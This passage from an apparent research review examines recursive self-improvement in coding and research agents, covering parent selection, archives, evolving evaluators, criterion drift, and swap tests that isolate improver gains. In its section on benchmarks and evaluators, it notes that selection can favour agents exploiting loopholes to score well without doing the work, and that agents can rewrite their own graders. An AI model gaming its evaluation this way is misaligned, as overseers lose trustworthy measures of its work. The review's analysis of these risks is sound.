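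The dips may have been partly due to chance, because the system tested each agent only once. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) estimates from the public logs that noise alone could make parent and child scores differ by about 3.3 points (one standard deviation). An agent that scored below its parent may therefore have been just as good. The archive also helps in that case, because it stops the system from discarding a good agent after one unlucky test.

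### How the outer loop picks a parent

Weak agents can lead to later gains only if the loop sometimes picks them as parents, but picking them too often wastes attempts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.3. Before either has children, A's selection weight is 0.5 and B's is 0.119, so the loop is more than four times as likely to pick A. Once A has four working children, its weight falls to 0.100, and the loop is about 19% more likely to pick B, which still has none.

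The exact rule has the same form as the one in Hyperagents, but with a fixed midpoint of 0.5:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *α_i* is agent *i*'s score, *n_i* the number of its children that can still edit code, and *p_i* the probability that a draw picks it. For A, the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 1/5. For B, they are 0.119 and 1. The loop draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and it leaves out any agent with a perfect score. No other agent's chance is ever zero, but a childless agent at 0.2 has only about a tenth of the chance of a childless agent at 0.5.

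Children that can't edit code don't count towards *n_i*, so an agent that produces only such children keeps its full weight. The fixed midpoint of 0.5 separates low-scoring agents better than high-scoring ones. If neither agent has children, one at 0.3 is 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one at 0.2, but one at 0.8 is only 8% more likely than one at 0.7. With a newer model that scores 0.7 from the start, the rule would hardly distinguish between good and better agents. Hyperagents avoids this because its midpoint rises with the archive's best scores. An agent at that midpoint is always about 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.1 lower, if neither has children.

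Parallel runs raise another problem, since several workers can pick the same parent before any of its children have a score. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), which describes agents that write proofs for the proof checker Lean, addresses this by also counting children that are waiting to be tested. Unlike clade-based choice, none of these rules use the children's performance.

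### Runs without an archive

Zhang and colleagues tested the archive by removing it, so that each working child replaced its parent. In a separate comparison, the loop always built on the best agent so far.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive (always the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy (always the best agent) | 39.7% | 30.0% |
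| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, finishing 27 and 24 points below the full system. A greedy version that always modified the best agent so far recovered about 17 of those points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. Only the remaining 10 and 8 points can be due to building on weaker agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0% is probably not just bad luck.

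His explanation for the flat result is that, without an archive, every working child becomes the next parent whatever its score, so nothing selects for better agents. The final score is the starting score plus the effects of all the edits, good and bad. He calculates that a run that peaked at 23.3% would be hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per edit. Even in the full system, the average edit added only 1.1 points, and a typical one fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

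He then simulated the runs with edits that had no effect on average, some helping and some hurting. The median best score was 51% with the archive and 24% without it, close to the 50% and 23% in the actual runs. Even when edits don't help on average, an archive can produce a steadily rising best score by building on the ones that happen to help, so a rising score is weak evidence that the agents are getting better at editing.

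The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection could explain the results. The effects of the real edits also varied less in the run without an archive, where changes in score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 7.2 in the full system. The lack of selection may therefore not be the only reason for the lack of progress.

In the Hyperagents experiments, the version without an archive had a median score of 0.0 on paper review (95% interval 0.0 to 0.560), compared with 0.710 for the full system. On robot reward design, the medians were 0.116 (interval 0.0 to 0.348) without the archive and 0.372 for the full system. Zhang and colleagues report that the full system did significantly better in both domains.

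The top of each interval is roughly the score of the best of the five runs. At least one run without an archive must therefore have fixed the answer format that kept the starting reviewer's score at zero, though 0.560 is not far above what guessing would score. On reward design, the best run without an archive matched the existing human design. So a chain of replacements can succeed, but much less reliably than the full system, whose weakest runs scored about 0.590 on reviewing and 0.355 on reward design.

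### Letting agents rewrite the parent-choice rule

People wrote the rules above for choosing parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let Hyperagents write its own. These runs began with random selection, and in each iteration the newest agent in the archive chose the parents using the rule in its own code.

| Parent-choice rule | Average test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
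| Written by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The scores are averages over paper review and reward design, and the starting agent's average was 0.030. None of the differences between the rules was significant, so the experiment can't establish that the agents' rule beats random choice or that the handcrafted rule beats either of them.

Within the first few iterations of every run, the agents replaced random choice with a form of upper-confidence-bound selection. This standard method adds a bonus to each agent's score:

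$$\text{bonus}_i = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here *N* is the total number of children so far, *n_i* is the number that agent *i* has, and *c* is the weight on exploration. With 50 children in total, an agent with four gets a bonus of 0.89*c* and an agent with none gets 1.98*c*. An agent's bonus shrinks when it has a child and grows slowly as other agents have children, so a neglected agent is eventually selected. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and several increased exploration when progress stalled.

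The agents probably recalled this method instead of inventing it, because it has been in the literature since 2002 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edits, had almost certainly seen it in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules performed worse than the handcrafted one because they had become complicated and sensitive to their settings. Good rules were also easily lost, because the set-up always used the newest agent's rule, regardless of that agent's score, and the next agent might come from a branch with a different rule.

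Having an archive seems to matter more than the rule for using it. Random choice from an archive averaged 0.428, while the two medians without an archive average 0.058.

### Sharing evidence between lineages

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful discovery stays in the branch where it was made. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, argue that this wastes much of the variety an archive preserves. When they ran their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent had only five of the nine tools they identified as important. The other four existed elsewhere in the archive.

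Their system picks two parents at a time and gives each of them both parents' records. These contain past code changes and an attempt at one unsolved task, with its log and result. Each parent then writes its own child. To choose parents, the system ranks agents by

$$\alpha_i\sqrt{\mathrm{nov}_i}$$

where *α_i* is the agent's score and *nov_i* its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The distance is 0 if two agents solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. An agent that scores 0.6 with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, while one that scores 0.4 with a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.16 and ranks higher. An agent's children usually solve many of the same tasks as it does, which lowers its novelty, so this rule can move on from a well-explored parent without counting its children.

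With 60 evolved agents each, the group system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the Darwin Gödel Machine 56.7%. On Polyglot, they reached 88.3% and 68.3%. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the run, two-thirds of the way through on SWE-bench and halfway through on Polyglot. The scores therefore don't measure how much each scaffold improved, but the comparison between the systems is fair in that respect. The two SWE-bench scores seem to come from different sets of tasks, because 71.0% is possible with 500 tasks (355 solved) but not with 60, while 56.7% is possible with 60 (34 solved) but not with 500. The Polyglot gap, equivalent to 12 tasks out of 60, is better evidence of the group system's advantage.

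Weng and colleagues also found that their best agent drew on 17 ancestors, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent drew on 9. That shows sharing took place, but not that it helped, since a system that combines two agents' records will count more ancestors either way. In another test, they deliberately broke an agent's code. The agent repaired itself in 1.4 iterations on average when it could consult a working relative's records, and in 5 when it could not. In an ordinary run with an archive, the outer loop can recover more easily by going back to an ancestor from before the fault.

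Sharing may also help because a single failure gives an improver little information. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He examined 145 edits that each began with one failed task. The child solved that task in 12 cases, fewer than the 16 or so expected if the choice of task had not affected the edit. The diagnosis prompt asks for general improvements, but an edit that removes the cause of a failure should still fix that failure more often than others, unless all the failures have the same cause.

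The Mendel Gödel Machine gives its improver more to compare. It edits an agent in one of three ways:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed attempt, as earlier systems do.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks, to find a recurring fault.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares attempts by agents from two lineages at the same task. The agent under repair does not copy the other's code, but works out what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

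The last method requires lineages to have tried the same tasks, so the system raises the chance that an agent's next task is one another agent has failed.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has many parts, each right or wrong, and it solves a task only if every part the task needs is right. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

$$p = s \cdot \Pr_{\ell \sim C}[\ell \in M]$$

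where *C* is the set of parts under suspicion, *M* the set that are really faulty, and *s* the chance of a successful repair once the improver picks a faulty part. If a failed task needs five parts and one is faulty, a random pick finds it one time in five. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only two parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. Another agent's success at the task can also help to rule parts out.

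The model assumes the comparison is sound, but if the two failures had unrelated causes, the parts they share may all be fine. In simulations where comparing attempts gave no advantage, the Mendel Gödel Machine did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which edits from one failure at a time.

In the real experiments, both systems had 200 tests and made 24 new agents with the same model. On the SWE-bench subset, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and to 74.6% without hybridization. The version without hybridization still had reaction-norm mutation, yet it scored below the Huxley-Gödel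 Machine, which has neither method. Either reaction-norm mutation needs hybridization to be useful, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few independent runs.

These are all development scores, but the researchers also tested the Polyglot agents, without further changes, on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, the starting agent solved 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they solved 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0% respectively. The Mendel Gödel Machine's changes were therefore useful beyond the tasks used to develop them, although each result comes from one evolved agent.

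*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the improver, a fixed coding agent, can read the whole search history. The agent can look up which program first solved a task, which later change removed that ability and which tasks tend to fail together. On hard held-out questions about payment data, the system scored 92.8%, against 78.4% for the next-best system. Yoo and colleagues attribute this lead largely to other features, such as trying out changes on the live system, so it isn't strong evidence that sharing the history helps.

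### What variety costs

Storing old agents costs almost nothing because each is a folder of text files, but making and testing their children is expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran the full Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench for 80 iterations, then a version without an archive for the same number. The full run cost about $22,000, more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the run without an archive.

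Much of that difference in cost may come from the full run producing more working agents, rather than from the variety of agents it kept. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and only children that passed a short first test went on to longer ones. About 41 of the 80 children in the full run could edit code, against 26 in the run without an archive, so testing them all on 60 tasks would cost about $14,400 and $9,100 respectively. The best agents also took a longer test, and stronger agents generally cost more to run. Extra money would probably not have helped the version without an archive much, since it had gained only three points in 80 iterations. The greedy version might have come closer to the full system if it had had the same budget.

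Testing takes most of the budget in Hyperagents too. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and reward design used about 33 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for editing and 51 million for testing. Each attempt to build on a weak agent therefore uses some of the budget that could have gone to testing a stronger agent's child.

Sharing evidence gets more information from the same tests, because the improver reads logs that the system already has. Weng and colleagues estimate about $13,000 for a SWE-bench run with or without sharing. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the Mendel Gödel Machine took 96 hours on SWE-bench, against 93 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and 40 hours on Polyglot, against 44. The benefit comes mainly later in a run, since at first few agents have tried the same tasks and the improver usually has only one failure to work from.

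## Letting the tasks and the evaluators change

A fixed benchmark can guide selection only while it separates better agents from worse ones. Suppose 55 agents each have a 95% chance of passing any task in a 60-task test. Although they are equally good, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck. An agent that had improved to 97% would pass only about one more task than the others on average, so it would be hard to pick out. As agents approach the top score, selection increasingly favors those that get lucky or exploit loopholes to score well without doing the work.

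An evaluator can also stop distinguishing better agents from worse ones while the agents can still improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research papers for an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, far above the human acceptance rate in the same dataset, so the search could no longer use its decisions to choose between agents. Its approval was also weak evidence of quality, because it agreed with human decisions on only about 78% of labelled papers.

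### Generating new tasks

A task separates agents only if some pass it and others fail. Task generators therefore aim for tasks at the edge of what the current agents can do, and raise the difficulty as the agents improve. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to systems such as POET (2019). POET kept a population of simulated environments, each paired with a controller that acted in it. It altered environments to make new ones, trained the controllers, and moved controllers between environments so that a skill learned in one could help in another.

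Newer generators use language models to write tasks. Some match the difficulty to the agent's success rate, and others turn its failed attempts into new tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu et al.) describes a coding system called Self-Play SWE-RL, in which one model alternately plants bugs in real code and repairs them. The model learns from the results of both jobs, so its bugs can get harder to fix as its repairs improve.

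Iacob and colleagues tried changing tasks on the robot reward-design problem from *Hyperagents*. The search began with a plain walking task, added walks with an obstacle from the 20th test, and added a wider obstacle from the 50th. On the held-out jumping task, the average score was 0.365, compared with 0.306 for a search that kept the plain walking task. All five runs with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five runs without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers fixed the schedule in advance, so the tasks did not respond to the agents' progress.

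New tasks may delay a plateau without preventing one. Zong and colleagues combined results from several papers and found that systems with changing opponents, partners, tasks or feedback improved in most settings, but their gains shrank as the runs went on.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine puts the evaluator inside the program that the agents rewrite. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too. Each version in the archive contains task agents, evaluators and an improver that can edit all of them. The search follows the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with its clade scores and single tests, and adds a procedure for changing the evaluator:

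1. The outer loop freezes one evaluator, which grades the work of every task agent until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the improver edits the evaluators in new versions along with the rest of the code. The outer loop tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of items with known answers.
3. At the checkpoint, the outer loop compares the challengers with the current evaluator on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if it scores higher.
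4. After a replacement, the outer loop erases every result that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the clade scores. It regrades an old agent only when the search returns to it.

Each checkpoint comes after twice as many tests as the one before, which limits the cost of regrading.

The anchor's answers come from people or from objective tests. For paper reviewing, they are human decisions to accept or reject, and for proof grading, they are human marks on solutions to Olympiad problems. For code reviewing, the answer is whether each patch passed the tests in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

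A challenger with a few lucky answers should not displace a well-tested evaluator, so the comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy:

$$BB(e) = \text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S_e,\; 1+F_e)$$

Here *S_e* and *F_e* are the numbers of anchor items that evaluator *e* has judged correctly and incorrectly. An evaluator with 10 out of 10 correct scores about 76%, while one with 45 out of 50 correct scores about 80% and wins.

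Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a replacement can go wrong. Let *Q(e)* be an evaluator's accuracy on the whole anchor. If every estimate is within *η* of this value, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \geq Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If each estimate is off by at most 3 points, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. If the loop tests every candidate on the full anchor, each replacement is a real improvement on those items. The result doesn't cover the papers or patches that the agents produce, which may look quite different from the anchor items.

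A new evaluator can redirect the search because the old results are erased. In a control run that kept them, the rankings of agents before and after an evaluator was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90.

In paper writing and on DeepSWE, the system scores evaluators on more than the anchor. It collects the generated papers or patches that the old evaluator accepted, and rewards later evaluators for rejecting them. Rejecting these items makes up a quarter of a challenger's score. Recognising good items in the anchor makes up half, and recognising bad ones makes up the remaining quarter.

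This made the paper reviewer less likely to accept generated papers, as intended, but also less accurate. A reviewer from the comparison search had accepted 45% of human papers and 64% to 86% of generated ones. The reviewer selected with the pool accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the system's own writers. Its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run and 88% for the one from the comparison search. Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with human and AI work. Similar acceptance rates show this only if the two sets of papers were equally good, and no human reviewed the generated ones.

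### Evolving and frozen evaluators compared

The comparison search also used the Huxley-Gödel method to rewrite the agents, but the evaluators that guided it stayed fixed. The table shows the best agent from one run of each search.

| Work | Measure | Frozen evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Held-out tasks solved | 21 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 116 of 166 | 119 of 166 |
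| Paper writing | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding gains are only two and three tasks. Coding agents already had tests to guide them, and the evolving code reviewer supplied an additional score. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's judgements can explain little of the gain. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer was more discriminating, accepting 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, but it took over after the search had created the winning coder. Adding the reviewer role may have helped in another way, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code that the coder and reviewer shared or both roles at once.

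Paper writing gives the strongest result. The gain was nearly as large at a similar search cost, with 38.8% acceptance. It also holds for the two reviewers that came from neither search. Together, they accepted papers by the best writer from the evolving search in 45 of 200 reviews, and papers by the writer from the frozen search in 13 of 200. But all four reviewers and the writers ran on GPT-5.5, so the papers may have become better or just more appealing to that model.

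The evolved prover's lead in proof writing depends partly on a grader from the same run. Without that grader, it averaged 4.03, which is higher than the comparison prover's 3.60 but about the same as a human-designed system's 4.08. It earned full marks in 48% of gradings, compared with 55% for the human-designed system. It also required more resources for search than the comparison prover did.

### Escher-Loop: rating improvers against one another

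A benchmark can also change while its scoring rule stays fixed. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) maintains two populations, task agents and optimiser agents. The optimisers rewrite both the task agents and one another. In the experiments, an optimiser is a program that builds prompts for a language model.

The difficulty is how to score an optimiser. One that worked on crude early programs could make large gains easily, while a better one that arrived later would have only refined programs to work on. Comparing their gains would favour the first. Escher-Loop therefore gives several optimisers the same task agents, scores the programs they produce, and treats each pair of results as a win, a loss or a draw. It turns these results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, the expected result for optimiser A against B is

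$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a rating. An optimiser rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 about 64% of the time. A win raises its rating a little, and a loss lowers it by more. The ratings need no extra tests, because the system has to score the new programs anyway.

This is a direct form of meta-level selection. An optimiser's rating depends on what it produces, and competitors start from the same material, much as in a swap test. But the ratings don't measure how well an optimiser rewrites other optimisers, and a new optimiser's initial rating is derived from those of its predecessors.

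Liu and colleagues tested the system on three geometry problems and compared it with OpenEvolve, which uses a fixed, hand-written optimiser. The clearest gain was on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The table gives average best scores for this problem and circle packing. Every version had the same token budget.

| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
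|---|---|---|
| Hand-written optimiser | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| 50 optimisers that never change | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving optimisers, all rated equally | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Evolving optimisers, random rating changes | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Best evolved optimiser, then frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the kissing number, the ratings seem to matter, since the system did much worse when they were equal or random, but each altered version had only three runs. On circle packing, a fixed pool of optimisers did as well as the full system. On the third problem, placing points to make the smallest triangle between them as large as possible, the frozen evolved optimiser did worse than the hand-written one, so what it had learned did not help on every problem.

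Elo ratings can't show progress by themselves. If every optimiser improved equally, their results against one another would stay the same, and so would their ratings. Liu and colleagues can still measure the task agents' progress, because the function that scores them never changes.

### Criterion drift

When the evaluator changes, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this criterion drift and point out that scores can rise solely because the evaluator changed.

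Suppose a writer produces 100 papers in each of three rounds, with a new reviewer each round. Each new reviewer is more accurate than the last on a balanced set of labelled papers, and judges the writer's papers the same way.

| Round | Sound papers | Reviewer's accuracy on labelled papers | Accepted by that round's reviewer | Accepted by the first reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 78% | 52 | 52 |
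| 2 | 50 | 82% | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 60 | 86% | 47 | 58 |

In round 2 the papers are no better, but acceptances rise from 52 to 60 because the reviewer has changed. The first reviewer accepts 80% of sound papers and 24% of unsound ones, while the second accepts 92% and 28%, which makes it more accurate overall but also more lenient. In round 3 the writer improves, but acceptances fall because the third reviewer accepts only 76% of sound papers and 4% of unsound ones. Having the first reviewer grade all three sets correctly shows no change in round 2 and an improvement in round 3.

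The anchor makes these reviewers comparable with one another, because they all judge the same labelled papers. But as Chen and colleagues note, it doesn't make their scores for the writer's papers comparable. In Iacob and colleagues' experiments, the writer with a fixed reviewer had an acceptance rate of 100% and the writer in the full system had a rate of 90%, each as judged by its own run's reviewer. Comparing these rates would make the fixed reviewer look like the better guide, so the researchers warn against it and use a common panel for their main comparison of writers.

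Keeping an old evaluator lets us compare earlier and later agents on the same scale, but only for a while. If a writing agent has learned what the first reviewer rewards, that reviewer will give it higher scores even when its writing has not improved. A panel of evaluators that was not used in the search is safer for measuring progress.

### A moving evaluator or a fixed anchor?

In their October 2026 census of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found only 14 in which the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests. Eight of the 14 reported no fixed external reference for those changes, though some may have used one without reporting it. The counts are approximate because an AI assistant proposed the classifications and people checked only some of them. In an earlier survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen and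 colleagues also found few fully automatic loops that rewrite their own definition of "better". They consider these loops the most consequential kind.

The case for letting the evaluator change is strongest when the work has no answer key. Researchers have labelled sets for judging papers, but nobody can list the correct papers in advance, so an evaluator has to grade each new one. A fixed evaluator will eventually face work its designers didn't plan for and may grade it badly, as the reviewer that accepted all 75 papers did. Coding agents have less need for a changing evaluator because tests can check their work directly. The small gains on DeepSWE and Polyglot are consistent with this.

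Without an anchor, however, a lenient evaluator and a weak agent can make each other look successful. *Who Grades the Grader* removed the anchor from a system with evolving metrics. Liu and colleagues' survey concludes from this study that an improvement in the agents' skills doesn't prove that the metric used to evaluate them is valid.

If an anchor's labels are biased, the evaluators it selects will tend to share the bias. Even good labels cover only the kinds of work that people have already judged. Like a benchmark, an anchor can also run out of room for improvement. When the loop tests every candidate on all *N* items, each replacement must get at least one more item right than the evaluator it replaces, so there can be at most *N* replacements. An anchor of 100 papers therefore allows at most 100.

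A system can choose parents with an evaluator that changes and still measure its progress with fixed tests. In their census, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting every change to an evaluator, with scores before and after on a fixed reference. Zong and colleagues recommend also testing agents with evaluators that the search never used and in contests against past versions. When agents outgrow the fixed reference, researchers can extend it with new labelled items, but they need to test some agents on both the old and new sets to keep the scores comparable.

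## Testing whether the improver itself has got better

Even a sound evaluator with fixed tests measures only the agents, which can keep getting better while the improver stays the same. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues therefore separate claims about the final system (product claims) from claims about the procedure that built it (process claims).

To support a product claim, that the last agent performs better than the first, researchers compare the two on held-out tasks. The most important process claim here is that a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one would. Neither claim implies the other. As agents approach the top score on a benchmark, their gains can shrink even while the improver gets better.

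### How far scores rise when nothing improves

Part of any development gain is luck, and that part can be surprisingly large. Chen and colleagues calculate its size for a null loop, in which every proposed change is useless. The loop scores a starting agent and then *N* altered copies in turn, accepting each copy that beats the best score so far. All the agents are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance.

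The first copy has one chance in two of beating the starting agent. The second must have the highest of three scores, which has one chance in three, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With 99 useless proposals, the loop accepts about 4.2 on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the starting score.

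Suppose every agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 6.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The expected gain is 2.51 times that, or about 16 points. The run would appear to have raised the score from 50% to 66%, but the winner would score only about 50% on new tasks. With 1,000 proposals, the false gain would be about 21 points.

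These figures assume that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. In a real run, the agents usually attempt the same tasks, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose every agent solves the same 20 of the 60 tasks, every agent fails another 20, and each agent has a 50% chance of solving each of the last 20. The average is still 50%, but luck now affects only a third of the tasks, and the expected false gain falls to about 9 points. If every agent always solved the same 30 tasks, all scores would be equal and the loop would accept nothing. The 16 points are therefore a reference figure, not an estimate for any particular system.

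Researchers can estimate the figure for their own system by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or random acceptance. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census, 17 ran such a control. Retesting the winners also helps. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

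Testing on new tasks corrects for luck, but not for a bias that the final grader shares with the grader used in the search. Suppose the search grader overrates long answers, and the agents learn to write longer ones, which adds 10 points to their scores. A final grader with half that bias would overstate the true gain by 5 points, however many new tasks it graded.

### Why a single run cannot isolate the improver

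Even an accurately measured gain may have occurred because the improver got better or because the system it was working on became easier to improve. In an ordinary run, the improver and the system change together.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. Suppose the run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B.

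| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are equally good, but the later one appears to be better by 0.7. Matching the starting scores would not have revealed this, since both were zero. Such pairs can easily occur in practice. One paper reviewer might score zero because it can't judge papers at all, and another because it puts good judgements in the wrong format, which needs only a small repair.

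Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the task agent always determines which improver comes with it, no number of ordinary runs can separate the improver's effect from the task agent's. The records would be exactly the same if the choice of improver made no difference. The assumption is strict, since random edits can leave two lineages with the same task agent but different improvers, which provides some information. But a system that changes its improver only through the edits it keeps comes close to meeting this assumption.

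The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents each include comparison runs in which the improver never changed. These show whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a whole run. After a few rounds, however, the runs with fixed and changing improvers contain different task agents, so comparing them no longer shows what the early and late improvers would each do with the same task agent.

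### The swap test

A swap test supplies the missing observations. Researchers run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system with the same budget, then compare the successors. If *g(s, I)* is the average gain that improver *I* produces from starting system *s*, the test measures

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) - g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

In practice it has four steps:

1. Make identical copies of one starting system.
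2. Run the earlier improver on some copies and the later one on the rest, with equal budgets.
3. Test the successors on tasks that played no part in choosing them.
4. Repeat the runs, because one pair may differ by luck.

The two groups may differ only in their improver, so the researchers can't include parts of an improver's own task agent with it. They also have to say which budget they matched, since groups that make the same number of proposals may use very different numbers of tokens.

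The result can depend on the starting system, as the format repairs in *Hyperagents* suggest. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether a result is for one starting system or an average over several. STOP's improvers were tested this way as early as 2023, and the revised version of *Hyperagents* comes close to such a test by transferring only the improver.

### MetaRSI: a gain of 7.2 points against 4.9

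*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on MetaRSI, which changes more than its scaffold. One part turns the system's attempts at tasks into training data, a second edits the scaffold, and a third trains the model's weights. A scheduler decides the order in which these parts act and can rewrite how each one diagnoses failures and proposes changes. After each full round, called a term, a further layer revises the scheduler. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B filled every role, so no stronger model helped.

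In the first term, the original improver worked on the starting system and released a better one. The researchers then gave one copy of the released system to the original improver and another to the updated improver, each with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, averaged over four benchmarks and five repetitions.

The updated improver led on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a command-line terminal), 1.7 on SWE-bench Pro, 2.6 on a set of 100 hard science questions and 3.3 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. These margins are small. The AIME lead, for example, is two problems out of 60. If the two improvers were equally good, the updated one would still lead on all four benchmarks about one time in 16, or more often because all four scores came from the same runs.

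The design is nevertheless the right one for the claim, and few other studies have used it. Its main limitation is that it starts from the released system. The layer that updated the improver had read the full record of the first term, which produced that system, so it could have learned what the system still got wrong. The test therefore supports the claim that the updated improver was better at continuing this run. Repeating it with a fresh starting system would show whether the improver was better in general.

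Tan and colleagues also continued both branches to a fifth term. The total gain reached 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without them. From the third term on, though, the two improvers were working on different systems, so only the second term is a swap test.

### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves agents that do machine-learning research. AIDE² consists of two nested searches. In the inner search, a research agent repeatedly edits code to improve a score, such as the accuracy of a trained model. In the outer search, a second agent rewrites the research agent. The outer search runs each rewritten version on a fixed set of research tasks, grades its solutions on data that the research agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only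 if its grade is the best so far.

Every research agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, which covers both its tokens and the cost of running its code, so a version can't win by spending more. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It began with a deliberately simple agent, AIDE₀, and accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Each agent's number is the step that produced it, so the last accepted version is AIDE₈₅. AIDE_human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

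Srikanth and colleagues present the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, but in the null loop, 99 useless proposals would produce seven or more acceptances about 11% of the time. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3, almost exactly the null loop's 4.2. Some proposals crashed and received no grade, and a null loop that allowed for this would accept slightly fewer, but the number of accepted rewrites is still little evidence of progress.

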